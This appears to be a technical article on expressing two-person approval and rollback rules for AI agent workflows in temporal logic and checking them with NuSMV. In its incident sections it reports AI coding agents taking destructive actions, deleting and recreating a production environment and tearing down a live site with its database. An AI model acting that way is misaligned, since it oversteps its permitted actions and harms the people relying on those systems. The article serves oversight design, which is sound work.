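# Checking two-person approval and rollback readiness in AI agent workflows with temporal logic and NuSMV

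## Agent workflows, the two rules and the idea of model checking

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or calling another program, receives the result and chooses again. Companies now let agents deploy software, move money and delete data, and many of them require that two people approve such actions and that there be a working way to undo them. Engineers can write both requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. A program called a model checker then determines whether any sequence of steps in a simplified description of the agent's workflow breaks them. NuSMV is an open-source model checker. Engineers developed model checking for hardware and communication protocols, long before agents of this kind existed.

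### The release agent

An agent workflow consists of the steps, branches, tool calls and approval points through which an AI agent carries out a task. For example, a company might use a release agent to put new versions of its software into production, the live system that customers use. The agent prepares a change by editing the code, running the tests and packaging the result. Reviewer A and reviewer B each look at the change, and each may approve it and later withdraw that approval, perhaps because a colleague has spotted a problem. At some point a backup job takes a snapshot of production, a saved copy that engineers can use to restore the system. Snapshots expire because storage costs money and an old copy of a busy database soon stops being worth restoring. Finally, the agent deploys the change.

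The events in this story can happen in almost any order. The snapshot may come before the reviews or between them, and a reviewer may change their mind a minute before the deployment.

An agent workflow combines a language model with an orchestration layer, the ordinary software around the model. The language model can only request tool calls, for instance one named "deploy" with a change number attached. Its requests are unpredictable, so the same task may produce an immediate request to deploy in one run and a request for more tests in the next. The orchestration layer decides which step comes next and carries out the tool calls. The gate is the point in that layer where a tool call is allowed or refused. Programmers write the gate as plain conditions, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result. Frank Dickson, an industry analyst, makes a similar distinction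 in *AWS推出Greenlight*, an article by the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (2026), which interviewed him about a new Amazon product for controlling agents. He says that the model's answers vary each time, while a tool call is a structured request with a name, fields and values, which logic handles well.

The software around a language model can limit what an agent is able to do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a working agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queues and starts one agent session per ticket. The session reaches the company's cloud accounts through read-only credentials, so it cannot delete a database even if the language model outputs a command to do so. An on-call engineer decides what to do about the diagnosis. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the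 agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can put a gate in front of the rest.

This is also why checking such a workflow may be feasible. The gate's conditions fit on a page, even though nobody can write down in a few lines what determines a language model's actions.

### Dual control and rollback readiness

Dual control requires two different authorised people to agree to a sensitive action. The release agent may deploy a change only while reviewer A and reviewer B both approve it. One person may not approve from two accounts, because the approvers must be different people, and the agent may not approve its own work, because it is not an authorised person.

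Banks and military organisations used rules like this long before software did, because one person can be careless, deceived or dishonest, and two independent people are less likely to fail together. With agents, small error rates also add up over many steps. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports an illustration by Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in which an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps gets through 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or nearly 37%.) A small error rate is much less tolerable when one of those steps replaces the live system than when a bad step only has to be rerun.

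Organisations also have a reason to enforce the rule in the gate rather than rely on good habits. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites these figures as a sign that review lapses are widespread.

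Rollback readiness means that when an action is taken, a working way to restore the earlier state exists. The release agent meets this condition if there is a valid snapshot when it deploys. A snapshot taken on Monday that expired on Tuesday would not make a Wednesday deployment ready for rollback, even though the log would correctly show that the backup job ran.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete, and the agent tore down the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the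 safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He had to arrange the recovery after the loss, whereas rollback readiness requires a way to undo a command to be in place before it runs.

Each rule is useful even when the other is in place. Two reviewers can both miss a fault, and then only the snapshot limits the damage. But a snapshot does not help customers who could not pay during the hours before it was restored.

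### The AWS outage of December 2025

Both rules bear on an AWS outage in mid-December 2025, whose causes Amazon and the press describe differently. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), that a system customers use to examine their AWS costs went down for 13 hours. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, as they normally would.

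Amazon said in a public statement on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". (In cloud computing, a role is a bundle of permissions that a person or program takes on.) Amazon afterwards introduced safeguards that included "mandatory peer review for production access".

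TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that a spokesperson called the disruption brief, which is hard to reconcile with its 13-hour duration. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

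The accounts conflict less about approval, though, than the argument over blame suggests. The employees described a change made without a second person's approval, and an overly broad role explains how such a change could reach production. Kiro's default setting would not have provided dual control either, because it asks only one person, the operator. Amazon's remedy comes closer, but The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the review covers an agent's production access. Anyone who wants to check the rule by machine has to answer both questions first.

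Shared permissions cause a separate problem, because if an agent acts under its operator's identity, the gate cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the operator's. AWS has since previewed separate credentials for every agent. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) cautions that an agent running under a broad role gets all of that role's permissions, whatever its identity is called.

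Another dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's retail website. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the original report and Amazon's denial that such a requirement existed. In a second statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with internal documents obtained by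 CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The denial does not affect the peer review of February, which is an AWS safeguard for production access in general. It is unclear from the public record whether the retail engineers ever worked under a sign-off rule.

### States, transitions and traces

To check a rule by machine, an engineer first describes the workflow as a finite set of situations and the steps between them. Verification engineers call this description a model, in a different sense from "language model".

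For the release agent five yes-or-no variables are enough to begin with. Has the agent prepared the change? Does reviewer A currently approve? Does reviewer B? Is there a valid snapshot? Has the agent deployed? A state is one assignment of values to all the variables, so this model has at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next, such as reviewer B approving or the snapshot expiring. A trace is a sequence of states that the system can go through by following transitions. Here is one in which everything goes well:

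| Event | Prepared | A approves | B approves | Snapshot valid | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no | no | no |
| Agent prepares the change | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reviewer A approves | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Backup job takes a snapshot | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer B approves | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent deploys | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

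Several transitions can lead out of the same state because the language model can choose different actions. The gate rules out some transitions. In the fourth row, for example, the agent may ask to deploy, but with only one approval, no transition leads directly to a state in which "deployed" is yes. If the snapshot expires after the fifth row, a correct gate blocks deployment again until the backup job takes a new snapshot.

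Even this small workflow has an unlimited number of traces, because the reviewers may change their minds any number of times. Once the agent has prepared the change, three events are possible besides deployment: reviewer A changes position, reviewer B changes position, or the snapshot appears or expires. Ten such events can unfold in 3^10, or 59,049, ways, and twenty in about 3.5 billion. Until deployment, however, all these traces stay within the same eight states.

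### Model checking and testing

Suppose a programmer builds the gate with a shortcut. The orchestration layer sets a flag, "cleared", to yes as soon as both reviewers' approvals are in place at once. When the agent asks to deploy, the gate checks only the flag and the snapshot. The team's tests all pass. The gate allows deployment with both approvals and a snapshot, and refuses it with only one approval or without a snapshot. It also refuses when reviewer A approves and withdraws before reviewer B approves, because the two approvals never coincided. But if A withdraws after both have approved, the flag stays at yes, and the agent can deploy with only one approval in place.

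A tester would probably have thought of that order in a workflow this small, but would be more likely to miss one in a larger system. Wheatley (2026) reports in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* that AWS compares the problem of finding rare faults in large distributed software to the possible orderings of a shuffled pack of cards, of which there are about 8 × 10^67. The company's response is a tool that pairs language models with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Model checking looks for the same kind of fault more automatically.

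A model checker takes a finite model and a rule written as a formula. It either reports that every trace of the model obeys the rule or prints a counterexample, which is a trace that breaks it. For the faulty gate, with the flag added as a sixth variable, the counterexample could be the sequence that the tests missed: prepare, snapshot, A approves, B approves, A withdraws, deploy. A test runs the actual software along one trace and doesn't check the others. A model checker covers every trace of the model, including those of unlimited length, because it works through the states, of which there are now at most 64, instead of listing the traces. However, it checks only the model, not the running software. If the engineer's model clears the flag on withdrawal but the real gate does not, the checker will report a pass, even though a test of that sequence on the real gate would fail.

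## Writing a rule in linear temporal logic

In the release agent's faulty gate, a stale flag let the agent deploy after reviewer A had withdrawn approval. A model checker can find that trace only if an engineer writes the rule as a formula that is true or false of any trace. Linear temporal logic adds a few symbols for order in time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it to the study of programs.

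### Propositions and operators

Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a single state. Here the propositions are the release agent's five variables, with the short names `prepared`, `okA` and `okB` (the two reviewers' current approvals), `snapshot` and `deployed`. The symbols `!`, `&`, `|` and `->` mean "not", "and", "or" and "if–then". The formula `p -> q` is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

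The temporal operators relate one position in a trace to others. LTL deals with infinite traces, so the faulty gate's trace, written out here, repeats its last state forever.

| Position | Event | `prepared` | `okA` | `okB` | `snapshot` | `deployed` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | Agent prepares the change | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | Backup job takes a snapshot | yes | no | no | yes | no |
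| 3 | Reviewer A approves | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | Reviewer B approves | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | Reviewer A withdraws | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6, 7, 8, … | Agent deploys; nothing changes after that | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Five operators look forward from a position i and three look back.

| Formula | Name | True at position i if | On this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
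| `X p` | next | p is true at i + 1 | `X deployed` is false at 4 and true at 5 |
| `G p` | always | p is true at i and at every later position | `G prepared` is false at 0 and true from 1 on |
| `F p` | eventually | p is true at i or at some later position | `F okA` is true up to 4 and false from 5 on |
| `p U q` | until | q is true at i or at some later position j, and p is true from i up to the position before j | `okA U deployed` is false at 3, because `okA` fails at 5 |
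| `p W q` | weak until | `p U q` is true, or `G p` is true | `!deployed W okA` is true at 0 |
| `Y p` | previous | i is not 0, and p is true at i − 1 | `Y okA` is true at 5 and false at 6 |
| `O p` | once | p is true at i or at some earlier position | `O okA` is true at 6 |
| `p S q` | since | q is true at i or at some earlier position j, and p is true from the position after j up to i | `!deployed S okA` is true at 5 and false at 6 |

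Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues (2010), in *NuSMV 2.5 User Manual*, give these conditions for every operator except weak until, which the program's LTL notation lacks. An engineer has to write `(p U q) | G p` instead. A formula is true of a trace if it is true at position 0, and a model satisfies the formula if every one of its traces does. (To state that some continuation exists, one needs computation tree logic, which NuSMV also accepts.)

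The past operators make it easy to pick out events. `deployed` stays true once the change is live, but `deployed & Y !deployed` is true only at position 6, the moment of deployment. I abbreviate that formula as `deploying` below. Positions 6 and 7 have the same state, but `deploying` is true only at position 6 because its value also depends on the previous state.

### Invariants

An invariant, in the strict sense, is a condition on single states that holds in every reachable state. As an LTL formula, it has the form `G p`, where `p` contains no temporal operator. An example is `G (deployed -> prepared)`, the rule that only a prepared change can be live. Of the 32 combinations of values, this rule forbids the eight in which `deployed` is yes and `prepared` is no, and it holds if the workflow can reach none of them.

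Checking an invariant therefore means searching for a reachable bad state. *Model Checking*, a course by NuSMV developers Cimatti, Pistore and Roveri (2003), describes this search as moving outward from the initial states in layers and checking each layer for a bad state. NuSMV has a separate keyword for invariants, `INVARSPEC`, and checks them with a specialised algorithm.

Engineers also use "invariant" loosely, for any rule that begins with "always". Take `G (deployed -> O okA)`, which requires that reviewer A has approved at some point by the time the change is live. It begins with G, but it is not an invariant over the five variables, because their current values don't always show whether A has ever approved. At position 6 of the trace above, the change is live, reviewer B approves and reviewer A does not. The trace obeys the rule because A approved earlier, before withdrawing. Another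 trace could reach the same state without A ever having approved, and would break the rule.

### Safety and liveness

Rules also differ in how a trace can break them. In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which are rules that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by treating a property as the set of infinite traces that obey it.

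A property P is a safety property if every trace that breaks P has a finite opening stretch that already settles the matter: however the trace goes on from there, it breaks P. Verification engineers call such a stretch a bad prefix. In symbols, where σ[i] is the first i states of a trace σ and β ranges over all infinite sequences of states:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[i]β ∉ P for every β.

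A property P is a liveness property if no finite stretch α is ever beyond repair:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The continuations β include sequences that the workflow cannot produce, so "Reviewer A eventually approves" is a liveness property even if reviewer A has left the company and can no longer approve.

| Rule | Formula | Class | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a prepared change can be live | `G (deployed -> prepared)` | safety (an invariant) | true |
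| No deployment before reviewer A has approved | `!deployed W okA` | safety | true |
| Reviewer A's approval is in place at some point from deployment to two steps after it | `G !(deploying & !okA & X !okA & X X !okA)` | safety | false |
| Reviewer A's approval is in place at deployment or at some later time | `G (deploying -> F okA)` | liveness | false |
| There is a valid snapshot again and again | `G F snapshot` | liveness | true |
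| Reviewer A approves at some point, and the agent does not deploy before then | `!deployed U okA` | neither | true |

For the first two rules, a bad prefix ends at the forbidden deployment. For the third, it ends two steps after the deployment, when the deadline passes. The fourth rule has no deadline, so the reviewer could always still approve, and there is no bad prefix. Both liveness rules begin with "always", so the first word of a rule doesn't reliably show whether it is a safety or a liveness rule.

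The last rule is equivalent to `(!deployed W okA) & F okA`, which combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way, and in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) they showed how to split a property represented by an automaton.

A model checker can refute a safety rule with a finite trace, but to refute a liveness rule it must show an infinite trace on which the good thing never happens. *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, describes such a counterexample as a finite opening followed by a loop back to an earlier state. For the fourth rule above, the loop would repeat the last row of the trace forever, with the change live and reviewer A's approval absent.

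### Approval before or approval after

"Every deployment needs an approval" could mean the second rule in the table or the fourth. The second is a precedence rule, which forbids one event until another has happened. The fourth is a response rule, which requires one event to be followed eventually by another. Cimatti and colleagues describe the two patterns in their course as "no output before input" and "if input, then eventually output".

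The faulty gate's trace satisfies the precedence rule, since reviewer A approved at position 3 and the agent deployed at position 6. It violates the response rule, because A's approval is gone by position 6 and never returns. If the agent deploys first and reviewer A approves the next morning, the trace violates the precedence rule and satisfies the response rule. An orderly run, in which both approvals are still in place when the agent deploys, satisfies both rules, because `F` includes the current position. A team that tested its formula only on orderly runs would not notice that it had written the wrong one.

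Some teams want the response rule, for example for emergency fixes that somebody reviews afterwards, but a gate can't enforce it because it can't make a reviewer approve a change later. A gate can enforce the precedence rule because everything that rule depends on has already happened when the agent asks to deploy, so the gate can look it up.

The precedence rule also needs the weak until. Suppose reviewer A rejects a dangerous change and the agent correctly never deploys it. Then `!deployed W okA` is true, but `!deployed U okA` is false because `U` requires that approval eventually be given. A model checker given the second formula would report this correct behavior as a counterexample. The mistake is easy to make because NuSMV has `U` but no `W`.

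Even the correct precedence rule accepts the faulty gate's trace, because an approval that A has withdrawn still counts as having happened. Dual control also requires both approvals to be in place at deployment.

### Turning a precedence rule into an invariant

The precedence rule is not an invariant over the five variables because the state does not show whether reviewer A has ever approved. An engineer can fix this by adding a variable that does. A history variable is a variable added to a model to record a past event. Here it could be `seenA`, which becomes yes when reviewer A first approves and never goes back. In NuSMV's language:

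```
init(seenA) := okA;
next(seenA) := seenA | next(okA);
```

The first line sets the starting value. The second makes `seenA` true in the next state if it is already true or if reviewer A's approval is in place in the next state. On the trace above, `seenA` is false at positions 0 to 2 and true from position 3 on, just like `O okA`. The precedence rule becomes `G (deployed -> seenA)`, a condition on single states. The two traces that had the same last state now end in different states, with `seenA` true in one and false in the other.

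Adding `seenA` doubles the number of combinations of values from 32 to 64, though the workflow can't reach all of them, such as those where `okA` is yes and `seenA` is no. It also lets the engineer use the faster search for invariants. The same method works for the other past operators. `Y p` needs a variable that holds the value p had one step earlier. For `p S q`, the variable is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and the variable was true one step earlier. Adding one yes-or-no variable per past operator therefore turns any rule that consists of "always" followed by a statement about the present and the past into an invariant. Recording the past does not help with the response rule, which concerns what happens later.

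A history variable such as `seenA` must only record past events. No other part of the model may depend on it, or adding it would change the workflow that the engineer wants to check. The flag "cleared" in the faulty gate also recorded a past event, but the gate used it to determine whether to allow a deployment.

### Runs that end

An agent's run is finite. It ends when the agent completes its task, or when the session crashes or reaches its length limit. There are two ways to apply LTL to such a run.

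One way to apply LTL to a finite trace is to repeat the last state forever, as the table above does. Alpern and Schneider treat terminating programs this way, and Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, describe it as a common approach in automated planning, where a plan also has a last step. The other way is to change the truth conditions so that they consider only states up to the end of the trace. This gives a logic called LTLf, with f for "finite", which has the same syntax as LTL (*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, 2020). *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for checking agents by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), uses LTLf to define safety for an agent's plan, since a plan is a finite sequence of actions.

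Under LTLf, `G p` requires p at every position through the last, and `F p` requires p at some position by the last. `X p` is false at the last position whatever p is, because there is no next state. The "weak next" operator is instead true at the last position.

Because of these changes, formulas that are equivalent on infinite traces can differ on finite ones. The third rule in the table, with its deadline of two steps, could also be written `G (deploying -> (okA | X okA | X X okA))`. If a run ends at the moment of deployment without A's approval, this version is false under LTLf because none of its three alternatives is true. The version in the table is true because `X !okA` is false at the last position, so the forbidden combination never occurs. A formula copied unchanged from an LTL textbook into a tool for finite traces can therefore express a different rule.

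"Eventually" also makes the verdict depend on whether the run has ended. While the run is still going, an unapproved deployment does not yet break the response rule. If the run ends without the approval, the rule is broken, so the end of the run acts as a deadline. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives the example of a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, has to eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, `G (w -> F e)` is enough, where `w` means that she wants to eat and `e` means that she is eating. On infinite traces, the same rule needs an extra variable for "melted" and three more conditions.

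Someone then has to decide what counts as the end of a run. An agent that waits over the weekend for a reviewer is presumably still running. If the session reaches its time limit a minute after deployment, the run violates the response rule, even though the reviewer might have signed an hour later. This choice matters less for safety rules, because a bad prefix violates them whether or not the run continues.

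Cavada and colleagues warn in the NuSMV manual that the tool's two main search methods for LTL can give different results when a state in the model has no successor. One method considers only infinite traces, while the other can also find finite ones. If the release agent's model had no transition out of the deployed states, the first method would exclude every trace in which the agent deploys, and could pass a deployment rule that the workflow violates. Giving each final state a transition to itself prevents this.

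### How often people and language models get the formula wrong

A model checker tests only the formula it is given, so if an engineer mistranslates a rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), the result may not show whether the workflow follows the intended rule. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied such errors using short translation exercises, mostly about a panel of coloured lights. The participants were students on a logic course at Brown University and 29 researchers who had met LTL before. When translating English sentences into formulas, two groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. Both students and researchers made fewer errors when translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the two student groups and 15% for the researchers.

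The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". The release agent's precedence rule is `G (deployed -> O okA)`. Without the `G`, the formula applies only to position 0, where nothing is live, so it is true of every trace and NuSMV would report a pass for any gate. One of the most common errors in reading formulas was mistaking `U` for the weak until. Half of one group of students did this, as did nine of the eleven in another.

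The later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found similar rates. Trained students got 21% to 25% of their formulas wrong, attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logic 34%, and near-beginners 63% to 66%. The groups did not all answer the same questions, and some of the symposium attendees had only fifteen minutes, so the figures do not show that experts do worse than students. When asked to write "red is on exactly once", 14 people gave `F (red & X G !red)`, which requires red to come on at some point and stay off afterwards but allows any number of earlier occurrences. The same mistake in a rule meant to express "the agent deploys exactly once" would allow repeated deployments.

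These exercises involved three lights, and most participants could not test their formulas in a model checker, which might have exposed some of the errors. But real rules are longer, and the people who write them are often not specialists.

Language models can now write the formula instead. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from English into PDDL were semantically correct. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes which actions are possible and what they change, so that a planning program can search for a way to reach a goal. A translation into PDDL has to describe a whole set of actions rather than a single LTL rule, so the same accuracy can't be assumed for LTL.

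Results for LTL itself are better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models each translate 15 requirements from real specification documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% (GPT 5-mini) to 83% (GPT 5.2). The strongest of these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Small models can write grammatically valid formulas far more often than correct ones. In *LTLGuard* (2026), one configuration of Mistral-7B, with added checks and examples, wrote valid LTL 92.8% of the time and correct LTL 38.5% of the time.

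In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the models did worst on the requirements that most resemble approval rules, which the average score doesn't show. The lowest result, 17% of attempts correct, was for a requirement that a manual override be allowed except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer had the form "if neither condition holds, then the override is allowed". The requirement was meant to restrict the override when a condition does hold, and that formula doesn't. The second-lowest result, 27%, was for a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while others may only listen. Like these two requirements, dual control is a rule about who may do what and when. The corresponding mistake for the release agent would be "if reviewer A approves, the agent may deploy", which a gate with no checks at all would satisfy. Fifteen requirements are a small sample, but checking the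 direction of every "if–then" by hand, as Newcomb and Ochoa advise, takes little effort.

People can also check a formula without reading it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a program takes several candidate formulas, finds traces that some of them allow and others forbid, and asks a person whether each trace should be allowed. Participants who knew essentially no LTL worked through sets of three to nine candidates, making a median of 8 to 13 judgements depending on the set. A trace in which the agent deploys on Monday evening and reviewer A first approves on Tuesday morning would be enough to separate the precedence rule from the response rule. Anyone who knows what the company wants can decide whether that trace should be allowed.

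## Dual control as a temporal property

The precedence rule `G (deployed -> O okA)` accepts a deployment even after reviewer A has withdrawn approval. A formula for dual control has to specify whose approvals count and when an approval lapses, as well as the order of approval and deployment.

### Definitions and neighbouring terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the rule "dual authorization" or "two-person control". In NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, two authorised individuals must approve a command before it executes. For system changes, two qualified individuals must approve and also implement the change, and both must have the skill to tell whether it is correct. In the release workflow, the agent implements the change, so people only approve it.

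NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* also requires that each person be able to detect incorrect procedures. In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry describes "two or more separate entities (usually persons)" who together protect something, such as a cryptographic key that no single person may use. A company could read "usually" as permission to make an agent the second entity, but the release agent's rule excludes this.

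None of these definitions specifies how long an approval lasts. In NIST's catalogue, each organisation has to decide whether a user's loss of the right to open a file takes effect immediately or only the next time the user tries to open it. A company faces the same decision about an approval if reviewer A approves a change on Monday and leaves the team on Tuesday.

Separation of duties is a broader principle than dual control. It holds that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of a paycheck, which the same person should not both prepare and authorise. These are different tasks that each need only one person, whereas dual control requires two people for the same decision. NIST treats the two-person rule as a special case of separation of duties, in which any authorised user can go first and any other authorised user second.

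In ordinary code review, one person writes a change and another reviews it, so two people know the change by the time it is approved. If an agent writes the change, only the reviewer knows it. A team that hands the writing to an agent but still requires only one review per change therefore has one fewer person who knows each change.

(Control engineers use "dual control" for something unrelated, a controller that steers a system and at the same time probes it to learn how it behaves.)

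### From approval afterwards to fresh approval

The formulas below use events because the variable `deployed` stays true once a change is live, so by itself it doesn't mark a second deployment. `deploy` is true only in steps where the orchestration layer deploys the change. `a` is true only in steps where reviewer A approves, and `b` only in steps where reviewer B approves. `edit` is true when the agent alters the change, and `withdrawA` and `withdrawB` are true when the corresponding reviewer withdraws approval. At most one of these events happens in each step.

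An engineer might start with `G (deploy -> F approve)`, where `approve` stands for `a | b`. This is the response pattern, so a single approval at the end of the month would cover every deployment that month. When approvals are events, the formula also rejects the orderly run, in which both reviewers approve, the agent deploys and nothing else happens, because no approval follows the deployment. It accepted this run when `okA` recorded a standing approval.

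"No deployment until both reviewers have approved" gets the order right:

```
(!deploy W a) & (!deploy W b)
```

The two halves have to stay separate. A and B never approve in the same step, so `a & b` is never true and `!deploy W (a & b)` forbids every deployment. The correct version still constrains nothing once both approvals have occurred, so the agent can deploy the approved change, rewrite it and deploy again without new approval.

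The formula `G (deploy -> O a & O b)` starts with "always" and mentions every deployment, but it is true of the same traces as the weak until formula, so it doesn't repair the property. `O a` becomes true at A's first approval and stays true, so the new formula excludes only deployments that come before both reviewers have approved at least once. The weak until already excluded those. Because the new formula looks as if it requires approvals for each deployment, it makes the reuse of old approvals harder to notice.

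What both formulas lack is a way for an approval to lapse. Let `resetA` stand for `edit | deploy | withdrawA`, and `resetB` for `edit | deploy | withdrawB`. The rule becomes:

```
G (deploy -> Y (!resetA S a) & Y (!resetB S b))
```

At every deployment, reviewer A must have approved at some earlier step with no reset since then, and so must reviewer B.

Each event in `resetA` rules out a trace that would otherwise pass. Without `withdrawA`, the formula would accept the faulty gate from the release agent example. Without `edit`, the agent could obtain approval for a harmless change and deploy a different one. Without `deploy`, it could use the same two approvals any number of times. Reusing approvals may not matter much if the agent only redeploys an identical version, but it matters a great deal if the tool call sends a payment.

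The `Y` is also necessary, because without it the formula forbids all deployments. A deployment is itself a reset, so `!resetA` is false at that step, and `!resetA S a` can be true there only if A approves in the same step. This is impossible because only one event happens per step. With `Y`, the formula evaluates the approvals one step earlier, before the deployment cancels them.

The table compares the rules on short traces in which nothing happens after the last event. "Approved afterwards" is `G (deploy -> F approve)`, "approved once" is `G (deploy -> O a & O b)`, and "freshly approved" is the formula with the resets.

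| Events in order | Approved afterwards | Approved once | Freshly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves, B approves, deploy | false | true | true |
| Deploy, A approves, B approves | true | false | false |
| A approves, B approves, deploy, deploy | false | true | false |
| A approves, B approves, A withdraws, deploy | false | true | false |
| A approves, B approves, edit, deploy | false | true | false |
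| A approves, edit, B approves, deploy | false | true | false |
| A approves, edit, B approves, A approves, deploy | false | true | true |

In the second-to-last trace both reviewers have approved and neither has withdrawn, but they approved different versions. A gate that only counts approvals would let this deployment through.

The formula is still correct only if one change is under review at a time. If there are several, each event needs a change number, because otherwise A's approval of change 41 and B's approval of change 42 would together permit the deployment of either. A model with three changes needs three copies of the formula, one for each change.

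Approvals that expire after 24 hours need an extra event because LTL formulas refer to steps, not hours. A timer in the orchestration layer can produce an event `expireA`, which the engineer adds to `resetA`. If the company decides that leaving the team cancels a reviewer's approvals, the reviewer's departure becomes another reset condition.

### Any two of five people

Most teams don't name two fixed reviewers but let any two members of a group approve. Suppose that five people are eligible, and let `f1` to `f5` stand for their fresh approvals, so that `f1` is short for `Y (!reset1 S a1)`. There are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and at least one pair must have approved:

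```
G (deploy -> (f1 & f2) | (f1 & f3) | (f1 & f4) | (f1 & f5)
           | (f2 & f3) | (f2 & f4) | (f2 & f5)
           | (f3 & f4) | (f3 & f5) | (f4 & f5))
```

No pair contains the same person twice, so a reviewer who approves twice still counts once. An equivalent version requires that, for each of the five people, at least one of the other four has freshly approved. This needs five conditions instead of ten, and the difference grows with the size of the group.

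The requester must not be one of the two approvers. The formula already ensures this if requests always come from outside the group. If a member of the group can make the request, the engineer has to replace `f1` with `f1 & !req1`, where `req1` is true while person 1 is the requester of the current change, and do the same for the other four members. When one of the five is the requester, four possible approvers remain, who can form six pairs.

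The agent makes the tool call, but a human operator usually gave it the task, so either could count as the requester. If the company counts only the agent, the operator can approve a change they asked for and then need just one colleague's approval. A company that wants approval from two people who didn't ask for the change has to treat the operator as the requester.

The numbers in the formula stand for people, but a gate works with accounts. If person 1 also controls person 4's account, a trace can satisfy the formula even though only one person was involved. The model therefore needs a reliable record of who controls each account, and that record has to come from outside the formula.

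### Approval rules in two tools for AI agents

Recent tools for checking agents contain approval rules with some of these faults. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the graph of an agent's workflow against written policies. Its "Deploy approval" policy is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, with "always" implied by the policy language. This formula requires approval after deployment. The paper bases the policy on the change-management controls of SOC 2, an auditing framework for service companies, so the policy was presumably meant to require approval before deployment.

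The tool checks a slightly different property. It translates the policy into an automaton with an idle state, a waiting state and a violation state. A deployment moves the automaton from idle to waiting, and an approval moves it back to idle. Another deployment during the waiting state moves it to the violation state. A run with one deployment and no approval passes because it ends in the waiting state. Xavier and colleagues state in a lemma that a run without a reported violation satisfies the formula, but this run is a counterexample.

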